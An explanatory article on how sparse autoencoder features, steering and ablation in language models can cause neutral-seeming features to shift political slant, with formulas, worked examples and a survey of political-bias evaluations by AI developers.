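# How neutral-looking features in language models become entangled with politics, and what steering them does to political slant

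## Features, steering and political slant: the background

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can change a model's answers by changing those numbers while it runs. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model whose internals anyone can inspect. Tam found a direction inside the model that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic ones, then asked the model which US locations are best to move to. The model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed towards the Democratic end of that direction, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed towards the Republican end.

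A political adjustment changed the answer to that question, even though the question didn't concern a party or a policy. Researchers also amplify or suppress parts of a model's internal state for non-political reasons, such as to make it more truthful, to control which language it writes in, or to change its style. If the part they adjust overlaps with politics, the model's answers on abortion or immigration may shift too, even if no one intended it.

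### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) and passes the list through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The numbers at any point in the model are its activations, and this running list is the residual stream. The model uses the final state of the list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

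A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and much of the research on model internals assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption more fully: each feature is a single direction, the model represents several features at once by adding them together, and only a small share of all possible features is active at any moment. A feature is therefore a direction in the activations that tends to be active when a certain concept or pattern is present. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular, which researchers call superposition.

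Nobody knows these directions in advance. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If h is the activation, the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet is

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + f_F(h)d_F

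Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, and F is the number of features in the dictionary. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the dᵢ together make up the part of the SAE known as the decoder. The number fᵢ(h), which is zero or positive, measures how active feature i is on this token. The vector b is a constant, the same for every token. The other part of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activities:

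fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned vector and cᵢ a learned number. Training penalises two things, the squared distance between h and ĥ and the total amount of feature activity. The distance penalty makes the SAE preserve what was in the activation, and the activity penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most. One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

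An SAE gives a useful but incomplete description of the activations. The reconstructions in Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Other descriptions are also possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE as the one true set of features, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's individual neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

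In experiments on artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that its SAE training method recovered features properly only if they did not occur together too often. If a musical genre and a political attitude nearly always appeared in the same texts, an SAE might never learn a separate feature for each.

### Steering, ablation and probes

To steer a model, a researcher picks a direction d of length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

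h' = h + αd

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push. A positive α amplifies the feature, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Tam's pushes were 15–30% of the activation's length. Much larger pushes tend to ruin the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that accuracy on a general-knowledge exam held up within a moderate range of strengths but dropped sharply outside it.

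Ablation removes a direction:

h' = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d is the amount of h that lies along d, so subtracting that amount leaves nothing along d. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, used ablation to check whether certain SAE features handled particular languages. Removing the features for Portuguese made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting Portuguese text and hardly affected other languages, but removing the features for English changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is spread over many features for general concepts. So when an ablation has no effect, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.

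A small example in two dimensions shows why intervening on one feature can change another. Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4) and the feature direction is d = (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Suppose another feature has direction e = (0.6, 0.8), which is not perpendicular to d. The original activation measures 5 along e. It measures 6.2 after steering and 3.2 after ablation, although neither intervention targeted e. In general, steering along d shifts the measurement along e by α(d·e), the steering strength times the overlap of the two directions. This holds only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Later layers can magnify the shift, cancel it or turn it into something else.

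A direction for steering can come from an SAE, from the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, or from a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain particular information. Tam's probes took a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers and converted it into a probability that a tweet's author was a Republican. The weights form a vector, which gave Tam the partisan direction, along which text by the two US parties separates.

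At the layer Tam chose for steering, the probe scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of tweets. Part of that gap comes from the difference in measures, because many tweets contain no political signal and they lower plain accuracy more. Even so, the comparison illustrates a limit of probes, which can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it when it writes.

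### Slant, and why neutral subjects carry politics

Contested content is text on questions where organised political sides disagree, such as abortion or immigration. Political slant is how far a model's answers measurably lean towards one side of such a question. A change in slant is easier to establish than a model's absolute position, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring how often a model agrees with left-leaning opinions and reporting only how much steering changes that rate. Party is also narrower than ideology. Tam's direction comes from congressional tweets posted between 2016 and 2023, so it may not match what left and right mean in another country or decade.

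Neutral subjects carry political information because people's tastes, where they live and how they vote are correlated, and models learn from what people write. The best-known evidence comes from *Why do liberals drink lattes?* by the sociologists DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015), which drew on 22,572 pairwise correlations from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, between 1972 and 2010. Liberals tended to prefer jazz, blues, reggae and new age music, while conservatives tended to prefer gospel and country. The two groups also differed on modern art, horoscopes and spanking children. Demographic traits alone could not account for most of the ideological differences in lifestyle.

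DellaPosta and colleagues proposed a social explanation, in which people mix with others like themselves and grow more like them. In a computer simulation, these two tendencies produced widespread alignment between opinions that had no intrinsic connection, and greatly amplified even tiny initial differences. Some links may have a more substantive basis. A later study, summarised in Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, found that liberals do like lattes more, and that attitudes to globalisation explained this better than income, gender or the local supply of lattes.

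The strength of these links is less clear. DellaPosta and colleagues counted 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations, but in a large survey even a weak correlation can be significant. *What's Not to Like?* (Praet, Guess and colleagues, 2022) combined survey answers with the Facebook likes of more than 1,200 people and found polarisation around news sources, opinion leaders and religion, but mostly not in sports, food or music. *Liberals and conservatives live differently* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study that tracked 61 everyday behaviours among more than 1,200 students in Texas and found consistent but small political differences. Other students who guessed at these differences were wrong about three in four behaviours, mostly because they imagined differences that did not exist. People write down their stereotypes as well as their habits, so a model could plausibly learn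 a stronger link between lifestyle and party than really exists, though none of these studies tested that.

The link survives in text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer Reddit users' party from comments they had posted in communities not devoted to politics. When the researchers pooled the model's most confident judgements for each user, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.799, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model was more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. In a survey analysis published by Fortune (2026), Democrats viewed Swift far more favourably than Republicans did, even after the researchers accounted for age and gender.

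Political leaning was harder to infer from texts about sports, music, fashion and films, which fits the Facebook evidence. The Reddit users came from two partisan communities, so ordinary users would probably be harder to classify. Lee and colleagues list geography and people's sorting into different physical surroundings among the possible sources of such correlations with politics.

Models can pick up political signals from neutral text when asked. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reviews research finding that models internally represent political perspective along roughly linear directions. Neither finding shows that a feature for country music is entangled with a partisan one, or that amplifying the country music feature would change the model's answers on immigration.

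### Three meanings of "entangled"

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "entangled" for at least three different relations between features.

Two features co-activate when they are active on the same token or in the same text, which can be measured by counting how often this happens. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and recorded which SAE features were active within the same stretch of 256 tokens. By this standard, a feature for country music and one for conservative politics are entangled if enough articles discuss both.

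Two features can also have overlapping directions. The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example above, d and e had a cosine similarity of 0.6. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing decoder directions, because they determine what a feature contributes to the residual stream, whereas encoder vectors act as gates. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "disentangled" to refer to a lack of overlap between the representations of different political dimensions.

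Finally, Siu and colleagues define entanglement as what happens when an intervention on one behaviour affects others. Only an experiment can detect this kind of entanglement.

On a large scale, features that often activate together also tend to overlap in direction. Li and colleagues grouped features by how often they fired together, and separately by how similar their directions were, and the two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. Features for mathematics and code, for instance, lay in one region. This result concerns broad clusters and may not hold for a particular pair of features.

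Co-activation is a poor guide to how a feature affects behaviour, however. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both fired on the word "green" when a model had to name the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect, apparently because that feature dealt with numerical colour codes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined many features and found that some mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly influence the output, and few do both strongly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

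Overlap between directions does not predict behaviour well either. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. One reason is that steering towards one behaviour can affect a second differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot predict these reversals because it is the same in either order.

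For politics, this means that a researcher has to test both routes separately. The first is collateral steering, a change in political slant caused by intervening on a feature chosen for a different purpose. When Siu and colleagues steered models to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements), political answers shifted by between 28% to the left and 25% to the right, depending on the model. The second is an intervention on politics that changes answers to neutral questions, as with Tam's lists of cities. Both are off-target effects, which are changes outside the behaviour the researcher set out to alter. Spillover from one political subject to another is also an off-target effect. Anthropic found that a feature for opposition to abortion moved Claude 3 Sonnet's answers on immigration more than a feature about immigration did.

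## Why neutral and political features overlap: theory and a test of it

A model's direction for country music could overlap with its direction for conservative politics for two reasons. The model has more features than dimensions, so it may not be able to keep all unrelated directions perpendicular. If this causes the overlap, steering the model toward country music could shift its political answers left or right, and the shift could differ between models. The two subjects may also appear together so often in the training text that overlapping directions help the model predict it. In that case, steering toward country music should usually shift the answers toward the politics it appears with, which in the United States would be conservative.

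### Crowding and correlated features

The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that neural networks use this. The drawback is that features interfere with each other. When one feature is active, the activation also has a small component along every direction that isn't perpendicular to that feature's own, so other features look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because then few are active together.

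Elhage and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to draw. Each network squeezed a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilt the original. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the rebuilt value is

f̂ᵢ = max(0, |wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. A negative constant bᵢ, together with the max, removes small amounts of interference by setting anything below zero to zero.

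The researchers gave such a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The features in those experiments occurred independently of each other, unlike subjects in real text, so Elhage and colleagues also tested features that always switched on and off together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals. With two such pairs and two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up perpendicular. With three pairs there wasn't enough room for this, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. With even less room, the network merged correlated features into one direction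 representing what they had in common. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

If language models behave like this, country music and conservative politics would have perpendicular directions when there is room, close directions when there is less, and a single shared direction when there is very little. Steering a model without affecting its politics would be hardest in the last case, because the model would have no separate direction for country music. Even a better SAE couldn't find one.

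The result on opposites means that two features that never appear in the same text can still interfere, so that amplifying one suppresses the other. Each member of Congress tweets for only one party, so a model might well represent the two parties' styles as opposite directions. Tam's partisan direction can't confirm this, because a linear probe trained to separate two groups always produces a single direction, no matter how the model arranges its features.

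Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their correlated features also always occurred together, whereas taste and party are only loosely correlated.

### Overlap that helps

Elhage and colleagues describe interference as mostly noise that the network has to keep small or filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this account is incomplete for real text, because interference between correlated features can be useful.

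They tested the idea on Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most frequent words other than common function words. For each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words occurred, as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros with no information about word order. They then trained the same sort of network on 1.6 million of these lists, compressing the 10,000 words into 200 to 1,000 dimensions in the main experiments. The true features are known in this test, unlike in a real language model, because they are the words themselves. The correlations between them are those of actual text.

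The formula for f̂ᵢ shows how interference can help. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so their dot product is positive. When "December" is present, it adds to the rebuilt value for "Christmas". This usually makes that value more accurate, since the two words often occur together. When "December" appears without "Christmas", the negative constant can cancel the small amount that "December" adds.

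The clearest example was the Beatles, whose name and members' surnames were too rare for the network to give them nearly independent dimensions. The network rebuilt these words badly when it saw them alone, with an R² (the share of variation explained) near zero. In real passages R² was above 0.5, because the surrounding words supplied the missing information. The network rebuilt "Beatles" better with context than without it in 81% of the test passages containing the word.

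This arrangement also needs smaller weights, which matters because training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A network that keeps features apart and filters out interference needs each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If the network relies entirely on shared structure instead, the total only needs to equal the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, that would be 200 instead of 10,000. Real text varies too irregularly to reach this ideal, but weight decay still favours overlap. At 200 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues saw words cluster by meaning, with sports in one region and proper names in another. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. So a model with more dimensions won't necessarily have less overlap.

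The network's learned directions for the months of the year formed a circle. The raw word counts showed the same cycle, since January occurs with February and December more often than with August. No two months' directions were exactly perpendicular. Seasonal words lined up with the months they accompany, such as "Christmas" with December and "summer" with the warm months. Pushing an activation towards one month would therefore also push it towards the neighbouring months and the associated season, and away from the months on the opposite side of the circle.

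The mechanism Prieto and colleagues describe could plausibly link November with elections in American text, though they did not study politics. The date would then overlap with political content without leaning towards either party. To change slant, it would have to occur more often with one side's language than with the other's.

Overlap also varied within a single network. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the features for months became perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. A test of one neutral feature is therefore weak evidence about another.

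Structure can also arise without correlation. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small network to predict where one US city lies relative to another, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. They used the 1,000 most populous cities and showed each pair only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers removed the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 22%. When they kept only the coordinates, it was 93%.

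Prieto and colleagues distinguish value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as latitude, from presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there. Places and dates can be coded either way. If a language model stores a city as a position, steering along "south" would move every city at once, and any political effect might come from the regions involved rather than from how often one city's name appears near a party's name. Nobody has tested this idea for political slant, and the networks Prieto and colleagues studied were far simpler than a language model, with no word order and very few layers.

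### What overlap does to a partisan score

A probe like Tam's turns an activation h into a partisan score

s = w·h + c

where w is the partisan direction, c is a constant, and a higher score means more Republican. Steering along a neutral feature's direction d adds αd to h, so it changes the score by

Δs = α(d·w)

Ablation subtracts (h·d)d from h, which gives

Δs = −(h·d)(d·w)

Both changes are proportional to the overlap d·w, so both are zero if the two directions are perpendicular. Steering multiplies the overlap by α, which the researcher chooses and which is the same whether the text is about Nashville or income tax. Ablation multiplies it by h·d, the amount of the feature already in the activation. If the directions overlap, steering therefore shifts the score on every text, while ablation shifts it only on texts where the feature is active.

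As an example with invented numbers, let w and d have length 1 and an overlap of 0.2, and let the activation have length 10. A steering strength of α = 2 is then 20% of the activation's length, which is within the range Tam used. Take one token from a review of a country album, where h·d = 3, and one from a question about income tax, where h·d = 0. For simplicity, set c to zero and suppose that the country music feature is the only source of partisan score in either text. The percentages are the probe's probabilities that the author is Republican.

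| Invented example | h·d | Score before | After steering | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Album review | 3 | 0.6 (65%) | 1.0 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| Income tax question | 0 | 0 (50%) | 0.4 (60%) | 0 (50%) |

Steering adds 0.4 to both texts. Ablation subtracts 0.6 from the album review and does not change the tax question. A researcher who ablated this feature and then gave the model a questionnaire about tax and immigration would probably see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the feature was unrelated to politics.

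Two randomly chosen directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. With α = 2, an overlap that small would move the score by only 0.03. The invented overlap of 0.2 is nearly 13 times larger, and would be hard to attribute to chance if it were found between a neutral feature and a partisan direction.

The dot product h·d can be nonzero even in a text that has nothing to do with country music, because other features that overlap with d also contribute to it. An SAE allows a narrower ablation that subtracts only the feature's own contribution, fᵢ(h)dᵢ. The score then changes by −fᵢ(h)(dᵢ·w), which is zero wherever the SAE feature is inactive.

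There is also a reason to expect steering to be less predictable. In Prieto and colleagues' network, overlap helps because related words tend to appear together. Steering adds the country music direction to texts where nothing else suggests country music, so the correlation that made the overlap useful is missing, but the model still receives the partisan part of the signal.

### Predicting side effects in advance

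The formulas describe the layer where the researcher intervenes. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, extends the reasoning to later layers and tests whether it holds. Let φⱼ(h) be the activity of some feature j at a later layer, given the activation h at an earlier one. For a small push, the change in that activity is approximately

Δφⱼ ≈ α∇φⱼ(h)·d

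The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) is the direction in which a small change at the earlier layer would raise feature j fastest. It has the same role as w in the partisan score, except that it depends on h, so the same change can raise a later feature in one text and lower it in another. Moving along a direction that overlaps with many of these gradients should change many later features.

Duan measured this for 300 SAE features in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two are small, older models that researchers often use for experiments. For each feature, Duan chose some 48-token Wikipedia passages that activated it strongly, some in which it was barely active or inactive, and some at random. Duan then added the feature's direction at the final token, with α = 1, and recorded two things.

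The first was stability, which is how consistently the push changes the output. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a number called a logit. If Δℓᵢ is the change in the logits on passage i, and m is the average change over all passages, then

stability = average over passages of |cos(Δℓᵢ, m)|

A stability of 1 means the push changes the logits along the same line every time. A variant without the absolute value also lowers a feature's score if its effect reverses.

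For the second measure, collateral spread, Duan took a fixed panel of commonly active features at a later layer and counted how many changed by more than 0.05. Another version divides this count by the average size of the change in the logits, so that a feature doesn't score higher just because it has a stronger effect.

To predict these results, Duan used only measures available before any steering. Some were geometric, such as the length of a feature's vectors and how crowded its direction was, measured by its average overlap with its closest neighbours. Others described how often and how strongly the feature was active, or how many other features were active with it. The rest measured how much the direction would change the logits if it were applied to them directly, skipping the layers in between. Duan combined these measures in a regression and tested it on features left out of the fitting.

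The rank correlation between the predicted and measured plain count of disturbed features was 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the version of stability that counts reversals, it was 0.55, 0.59, 0.40 and 0.45, in the same order. These predictions did not use how strongly a feature normally activates. Averaged over eight measures of side effects, they beat predictions from activation strength alone by 0.18 to 0.39. Duan also checked whether the predictions of stability merely picked out features with large effects. Correcting for this removed most of the predictive power in Gemma-2-2B, but much of it remained in the other three models.

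The best measure varied across models. In GPT-2-small, crowding was the best predictor of the plain count, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was the direct effect on the output, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest correlation was 0.35, between stability and the length of the feature's encoder vector.

Predictions based on co-activation alone correlated only weakly with the plain count, at 0.20 in GPT-2-small, 0.19 in Pythia-70M and 0.11 in Gemma-2-2B. This is a reason to be cautious about using how often neutral and political features fire together to predict what steering will do.

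These results conflict less with Ong and colleagues' than they may seem to. Duan's rank correlation of 0.47 for crowding, when squared, accounts for about 22% of the variation in ranks, close to the 19% that cosine similarity explained at best in Ong and colleagues' experiments. The studies also differ in that Duan predicted how much a push would disturb in total, while Ong and colleagues tried to predict which behaviours it would disturb. Predicting effects on political slant requires the second kind of forecast, which seems harder.

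Duan then tried using the predictions to choose features. Duan used a regression to rank features left out of its training data, then compared a group predicted to be clean with a group predicted to be messy. Each group had 25 to 32 features and was tested on new passages. The table shows the main comparison for each model. Higher stability and lower spread are better.

| Model in Duan's test | Stability, clean and messy groups | Spread per unit of effect, clean and messy groups |
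|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

The method picked features that were better on both spread and stability only in GPT-2-small, and the spread result there was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. It improved stability in Pythia-70M and reduced spread by about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement in Gemma-2-2B was statistically significant but tiny. When Duan switched Llama-3.1-8B to an SAE with four times as many features, prediction still worked, but the method helped less reliably in choosing features, and it improved stability instead of spread.

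Stability in Llama-3.1-8B was low, at around 0.2, so a feature's effect on one passage bore little resemblance to its average effect. If the same holds for political effects, the change in slant on a few prompts may be a poor predictor of the change on others.

Duan measured how much steering spread to other features in general, using Wikipedia text, and did not measure political slant. A feature could disturb dozens of later features that have no connection with politics, or just one that changes answers about abortion. The pushes were also so gentle that, in GPT-2-small, the difference between the original and steered output distributions rounded to zero at three decimal places. The advantage in spread held in that model at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but weakened at 2, so the predictions may be less useful for the stronger pushes that people use to change a model's answers.

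Geometry also helps predict whether steering achieves its intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, derived steering directions from pairs of contrasting examples for 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the resulting direction. Different prompt styles gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions worked about equally well. A researcher might therefore be able to compute d·w for several candidate directions and use the one with the least partisan overlap. Braun did not try this, and the formula for later layers suggests it would not always work.

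### Are the units of a model already clean?

In a language model, a neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as then multiplying a fixed vector by that number and adding the result back to the stream. Superposition became popular partly because it explained why many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. If models pack unrelated concepts into shared units, some overlap between neutral and political subjects would be an accident of that packing.

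Several researchers disputed this in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published that October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the classic evidence for arbitrary packing. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

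In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. In another Qwen model, they found that most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which fits what Arora and colleagues found about the sparsity of neurons. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles, such as one for Colorado that had a rare second role for tornadoes.

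Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". A researcher who looked only at the inputs might have concluded that the model had entangled religion with hacking.

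The debate isn't settled. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to predict almost as well as with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The larger number makes large models harder to describe in full, although it doesn't show that their neurons mix unrelated concepts.

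If Cammarata is right, neurons that respond to both ice hockey and gun control for no reason are rare, and so are changes in slant caused by turning them up. Overlap that reflects real associations in text would remain. Cammarata's own example is a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Cammarata reasonably counts these related responses as offshoots of one main function. By the same standard, a country music neuron that also responded weakly to churches and pickup trucks would count as clean. Its output could still favour words common in conservative writing, because that made the model better at predicting text. The estimate of 90% is therefore compatible with a great deal of political overlap.

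Even if each neuron represented only one concept, some accidental overlap between neutral and political features would remain. A neuron adds its output vector v, scaled by its activation a, to the residual stream. This changes the partisan score by a(v·w), where w is the partisan direction. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B has far more neurons than the 4,096 dimensions they all write to, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another.

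Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study a consequence of this crowding in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Even when each component has a clear meaning, the shared stream can create strong connections between components that are never active together on real text. These connections therefore do little harm in normal use. But steering can activate a feature in texts where it would never normally appear, so it might produce a political effect through a connection that the model hardly ever uses.

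One way to tell accidental overlap from learned overlap would be to compare models. If amplifying a country music feature moved answers to the political right in many separately trained models, chance would be a poor explanation. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar comparison for finding neurons that mix unrelated concepts, but their experiments showed that correlations in the data influence which features share space, even when they share it only because the model has too little room to keep them separate. Models trained on similar text might therefore repeat some of the same accidental overlaps.

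## How political slant is measured, and whether the tests would notice a side effect

To find out whether amplifying a country music feature moves a model's answers to the right, a researcher has to measure the model's political slant before and after. Researchers built most existing tests to compare different models. A test that works well for that purpose can still miss a small shift caused by steering, or show a shift that didn't happen.

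### Three kinds of test

A forced-choice test presents a statement such as "The government should regulate corporations more" and accepts only a rating. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) used 70 items in the style of the Political Compass, a public quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. The models chose from five labels between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and the researchers scored these from −2 to 2 and combined the scores into positions on four scales from 0 to 100. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) took its neutral questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia.

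Forced-choice tests are easy to run and can be scored without interpreting any text, but their results depend heavily on wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in otherwise matching multiple-choice questions. Across seven models with downloadable weights, the swap reversed the side the model took in 24% of question pairs.

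In an open-ended test, the model writes freely. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes questions such as "What role does the border play in security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests?" Someone then has to decide which way each answer leans. When there are thousands, researchers usually use a second language model, known as a judge or grader.

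Paired prompts give a model the same task from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic*, a news article about the method, gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. The judge compares the two answers and would give a low score if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

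### The developers' own evaluations

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. A Claude model grades the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The other two are how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model being tested refuses.

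In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Some models ran with their public system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and others without one, so the small gaps mean little.

Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from humorous stories and requests to persuade the user. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site also ran 36 prompt pairs of its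 own on the Sonnet and Haiku models, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This result fits Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

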